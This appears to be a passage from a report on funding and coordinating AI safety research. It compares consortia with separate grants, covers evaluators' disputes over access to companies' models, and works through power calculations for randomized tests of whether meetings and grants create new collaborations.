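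The non-profit FAR.AI runs the Alignment Workshops, which bring together safety researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces that the workshops will increase from two to three a year and reach new regions, including Asia. FAR.AI also plans to train more than 20 fellows a year and start a team to work with governments on how to check companies' safety claims.

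The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has a broader aim and is one of the few bodies that set out to connect the safety and ethics communities. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and invites both people who work on present harms and people who worry about future ones. The evidence from Harvard on meetings between people from different specialisms is not encouraging, though a conference that people attend every year may do more than a single 90-minute session. Organisers could test whether meeting leads to collaboration, at almost no cost, by assigning seats at random and later counting joint papers.

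Governments cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which until late 2025 was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include the UK, the US, Japan, Canada and the EU. They have tested models together and compared their methods so that they can interpret each other's results consistently. The new name describes this technical work and omits the word "safety". The institutes control their own staff and budgets, so they can carry out what they agree to do. But a new government can change an institute's priorities or close it, and the network has no independent income.

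Some of these institutes also pool money, which few members of Europe's ERA-NETs did. The Canadian and Australian institutes are among the funders of the Alignment Project, alongside companies and foundations.

### Money that depends on the AI companies

The next increase in funding may come from the companies whose systems the field studies. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI is worth about $130 billion. In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. Those shares would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion.

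Safety research may get little of this money. Anthropic's safety work will stay in the company, and its example of a possible use for the fund is helping workers whose jobs AI affects. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and curing diseases, but has not said how much of that will go to model safety.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. If even 1 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would provide $400 million a year, almost three-quarters of what all the funders in the table gave in 2025.

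Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies being examined. If their share prices fell sharply, several funders would have less to give at the same time, so researchers could not simply switch funders. American biomedical laboratories lost staff after much smaller funding interruptions. Researchers whose funding comes from a company's shares may also find it harder to criticise that company, even if nobody asks them not to.

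Researchers have some protection from a donor's displeasure when someone else runs the fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund's total. The UK AI Security Institute ran the selection, so a researcher who displeased OpenAI could still have won a grant.

Coefficient Giving is preparing for the new money by encouraging organisations to grow now, because they need time to hire people before they can use larger grants well. This makes sense if the money arrives, but if it doesn't, organisations that have doubled or tripled in size will need Coefficient Giving to keep funding them or will have to lay off staff. Resolution, which has no other funder so far, hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown results.

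## Which findings carry over to AI safety research, and what would they change?

Grants for AI safety research will probably help people outside the field's established groups most, as similar grants did in Europe. A large consortium would probably also be slow and expensive to coordinate. But earlier programmes mainly funded universities, which could study most of their subjects without a company's permission. Safety researchers often need models that belong to a few competing companies. The case for a consortium is therefore stronger than the European record suggests, provided that it mainly supplies access, computing power and common tests and lets its members choose their own research.

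### Do the same conditions hold?

Collaboration in EU-funded networks fell after the funding ended. AI safety funding is growing so quickly that a group whose grant runs out has a good chance of winning another. Ties formed today may therefore last for years, as in HiPEAC, without showing that they could survive without funding. A fall in AI companies' share prices would be a harder test. Job changes also complicate the comparison. When staff from AISI and Timaeus came together in Resolution, any ties between the two groups became ties within one organisation, which a count of collaborations between institutions would record as a loss.

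A study of European regions found that previously unconnected partners gain most, and this seems likely to apply to AI safety. The field has many such potential partners, since most safety papers at the main conferences now come from people with no visible connection to the established groups. A funder that favours joint proposals, as Schmidt Sciences does, could limit the preference to partners who have never published together. But newcomers may need access to a model as much as a salary, and an ordinary grant provides only the salary.

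The Harvard experiment on brief meetings is harder to apply. Boudreau and colleagues described its conditions as a best case, because the participants worked in one university system, in the same area, and had a grant to apply for. Even under these conditions, having published together before raised a pair's chance of applying together by more than 11 percentage points, at least 80 times as much as the meeting did. Committed safety researchers already meet at workshops, in shared offices and on forums, so one more event would add little for them. Such an event could do more for outsiders, but at Harvard only people in the same specialism seemed to benefit.

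Meetings may have more influence on what people study. Lane and colleagues found that pairs who had shared a room were more likely to publish in journals on advanced imaging, the subject of the event (21 per cent compared with 6 per cent). These must be percentages of joint papers, because very few pairs published together at all. The counts are therefore small. If the result holds elsewhere, an organiser's choice of subject could matter more than how many collaborations follow.

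The evidence on how hard it is to coordinate research comes from projects spread across several universities. A safety consortium could have fewer members than the average FP6 network, and they could be closer together. But AI companies would add a difficulty that most academic partners don't, because each company would want to control what its rivals could learn.

Whether dense connection would narrow AI safety research depends on the question being studied. In the network models, it narrowed research when rival methods were nearly equal and the evidence was noisy. A researcher can often find out within hours whether a new attack gets past an AI system's safeguards, so telling everyone the result does little harm. It is much harder to test whether a training method would stop a more capable future system from deceiving its users. Groups that share early, noisy results on that question could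 all drop a good method.

### Who controls the models and the money?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders often get only "black-box" access, where they can send a model inputs and study its outputs, and that even this is at the developer's discretion. "White-box" access includes the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activity. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that deeper access gives more reliable results but raises the risk of leaks. Companies can reduce that risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

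Even a promise of deep access can lead to a dispute. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research then planned to send six researchers to OpenAI for a four-month pilot. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called the claim a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

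METR had better access at Anthropic, where it studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could publish its main conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A partnership on these terms can produce useful joint work while giving other researchers little evidence to build on.

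Governments can also lose access to models or take it away. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, although by December it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In June, Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). A consortium with members in several countries could suddenly lose part of its shared access.

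Rival companies sometimes share measurements without a grant. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training, and proposed that companies use the measure to help set common limits on progress. Anthropic published its own record the next month. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the exchange but said that labs rarely share such data.

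Funders of AI safety research also have more power than the European Commission had. Universities could take a network's money and ignore its plans, because they got most of their funding elsewhere. Coefficient Giving, which provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, could probably get non-profits to plan their research together, though a mistaken plan would then do more damage.

### Plans that date quickly

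A consortium usually agrees on its work at the start of a multi-year grant. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The length of task that AI systems can complete alone has recently doubled about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. On that trend, if a study takes 18 months to design, run and publish, the newest systems at publication can complete tasks more than 20 times as long as the newest systems could when the study began.

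Shared tests also become outdated. CORE-Bench measures whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. A five-year consortium that adopted CORE-Bench in 2024 would have needed a new test before the end of its second year. Access agreements and data formats should last longer. A funder could therefore commit money to these for five years but decide on research topics one year at a time, keeping the rest of the money in reserve as ARIA did.

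AI systems are also doing more of the research itself. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate for August. Anthropic was measuring its own work, but outside evidence points the same way. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that AI's help was much of the reason.

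AI systems could make coordination easier. If an AI system can rerun a laboratory's experiments from the laboratory's code, another group can check and extend that work without months of help from the people who did it. The group may then have no reason to add those people as co-authors, so the field could become more integrated while its co-authorship network stayed the same or became sparser.

Advice from AI models could also make separate groups less independent. The Next Web reports that in one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude's choice of what to do next at a difficult point in a project held up against a human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The better this advice gets, the more researchers will follow it. Thirty groups that ask the same model what to try next may run similar experiments even if they never talk to each other. A funder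 could encourage them to use different companies' models, but those models may share some blind spots.

### The case for a large consortium

The best argument for a consortium is that its members would not each have to negotiate and pay for the same things. If 20 research groups separately sought deep access to the models of five companies, they would need 100 agreements. A consortium would need 25, five with the companies and 20 with its members, and would pay for lawyers and security only once.

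A joint body could also refuse terms that a small group might have to accept. Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce have all worked inside OpenAI, and Transluce said that its access, like Apollo's, fell short of an employee's. If the four had negotiated together, they might have agreed on a minimum level of access and on what the company could redact. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Those evaluators could all ask for the same terms.

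Shared tests let people compare how well different companies' safeguards work, which they can't do if each company chooses its own measures. Someone has to maintain the tests and replace them when they become outdated, but a single group gets little credit for this work.

Leaving computing power idle is expensive. A group that bought 1,000 chips but needed them for only two weeks a year would leave them unused 96 per cent of the time, whereas 20 such groups could share them and use them for 40 weeks. Renting solves part of this problem, but a consortium could negotiate a lower price. The consortium might still have far less computing power than AI companies' own safety teams. Anthropic uses a very large amount of computing for research, and it estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of that in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6%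 of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Joint bargaining for access to companies' models faces two serious objections. A company can turn down a consortium as easily as it can turn down a government institute, so bargaining jointly may achieve little unless the law or public pressure supports it. Wider access also makes a leak more likely. If each of 20 groups independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Keeping the models on the companies' servers would lower the risk for each group.

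Members can get these benefits without writing papers together or following a common research plan, which is where the Networks of Excellence struggled most. The benefits are therefore a stronger argument for a shared facility than for a network. They also suggest opening the facility to researchers outside the consortium, who are the most likely to lack access now.

### The case for small, separate grants

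Separate grants let a funder back more ideas. If each approach had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing something useful, forty small grants for different approaches would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). A consortium that spent the same money on the five approaches its members could agree on would have a 23 per cent chance.

This assumes that a small grant gives an approach the same chance as a large one. If an approach only works with a huge training run, forty small grants could all fail. So the two sides disagree partly about how small a useful project can be. Mathematical theory and experiments on models that anyone can download need relatively little money. Tests of the newest closed models may need more than a small grant can buy.

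Small grants are also easier to start and stop, which matters when a project can become obsolete within a year. They leave researchers freer to criticise AI companies, too. The members of an access consortium would know that a harsh report could end access for all of them. Even METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, relies on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them, as Chan and Huamani note. A group that works only on downloadable models depends less on the companies.

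Separate grants don't prevent duplication, but a funder could publish a list of what it has funded, which costs very little. On the present evidence, it seems best to spend most of the research money on separate grants and a smaller part on a shared facility that all the grant holders can use. The facility should get a larger share if companies agree to give it access that they refuse to individual groups.

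### A test that a funder could run

A funder could learn what its money changes by building a comparison into an ordinary call for proposals. Suppose 200 researchers apply. The funder invites them all to a meeting and later gives 50 of them two-year grants.

Before announcing the call, the funder would save a copy of the field's co-authorship network, including links from preprints, company reports and forum posts. At Harvard, six of the 52 pairs who applied together had already published together, and a funder without an earlier record would count such partners as new.

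At the meeting, the funder would randomly assign people to five rooms of 40. It would choose the winners in the usual way, but keep the ranking to identify the near-misses later. Two years after the grants end, it would count the new papers each pair has written together, and compare the topics, references and methods of everyone's recent work with their work before the call. It should publish this plan in advance so nobody can pick the most flattering measure afterwards.

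If the grants ran from 2028 to the end of 2029, the test's final results would arrive at the end of 2031, when AI safety research may look very different. The funder could get earlier signs from joint applications within weeks and from shared code within a year. The final results might also still apply, because how people find partners may change more slowly than the models they study.

### What could 200 applicants show?

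The 200 applicants form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. Each of the five rooms of 40 contains 780 pairs, so 3,900 pairs share a room and 16,000 do not. The table shows the effect of a 75 per cent increase, the Harvard estimate, if ties were as rare as at Harvard (0.16 per cent of pairs in different rooms) or more common.

| Rate of new ties between people in different rooms | Ties between rooms | Ties within rooms, no effect | Ties within rooms, 75% effect | Chance of detecting the effect |
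|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 26 | 6 | 11 | about 30% |
| 0.5% | 80 | 20 | 34 | about 70% |
| 1% | 160 | 39 | 68 | about 95% |

At the Harvard rate, the result depends on about five extra ties, and one sociable researcher who joined several projects could produce most of them. Even if the meeting had worked, the funder would probably find no statistically significant effect and might wrongly conclude that meetings are useless. Combining four such calls would give it about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they treat the pairs as independent.

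Safety researchers may form ties more often than the Harvard participants did, because their field is smaller. The funder could check this using the network data saved before the call. But the effect on ties after four years is likely to be smaller than the effect on applications after a few weeks. If meetings raised the rate of lasting ties by only a fifth, from 0.16 to about 0.19 per cent, the funder would need about 40 calls.

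Choosing the pairs of researchers in advance is more efficient. *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs* (Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that did this at the University of Florida. The team mapped who had worked with whom, matched 15 pairs of similar research communities, and randomly chose one community from each pair. In each chosen community, they picked two people who had not collaborated for three years and whose collaboration would most reduce the average path length. They offered these pairs of researchers money to apply for a grant together, but only eight of the 15 agreed.

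An AI safety funder could pick 60 pairs of applicants with related interests who had never worked together, and offer 30 of the pairs, chosen at random, money for a small joint project. Suppose every pair accepted, and 30 per cent of the funded pairs were still publishing together two years after the project ended, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The funder would then expect nine lasting collaborations among the funded pairs and about one among the others, and would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result.

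If only about half the pairs accepted, as in Florida, the funder would expect five lasting ties, and its chance of detecting an effect would fall to about 27 per cent. It could not leave the pairs who refused out of the analysis, because those who accept probably already get on better. It would need about 70 pairs in each group, or 140 in total. Since 200 people can form only 100 pairs without anyone appearing twice, this would take two calls.

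The comparison with near-misses has similar limits. Suppose the funder compares the 30 lowest-ranked winners with the 30 highest-ranked losers, and six of the losers have a lasting new collaborator from another organisation. At least 15 of the winners would need one for the difference to be statistically significant, so the grants would have to more than double the rate.

The measured effect would be too small if some unsuccessful applicants found similar grants elsewhere. If 40 per cent of them did, a true effect of 30 percentage points would appear as 18. The funder could correct for this by dividing 18 by 0.6, much as the Swiss mobility study did, but it would need nearly three times as many people to get an estimate as precise as if none of them had found other grants.

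Changes in topic are easier to detect than new collaborations, because nearly every applicant will publish something but very few pairs of applicants will publish together. Suppose the funder measures the share of each person's later papers on subjects new to them, and this share has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 30 winners and 30 losers, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 15 points. Combining four such calls would reduce it to about 8. Several AI safety funders already run calls together, so they could agree on one design and pool their results instead of waiting for one funder to hold four calls.
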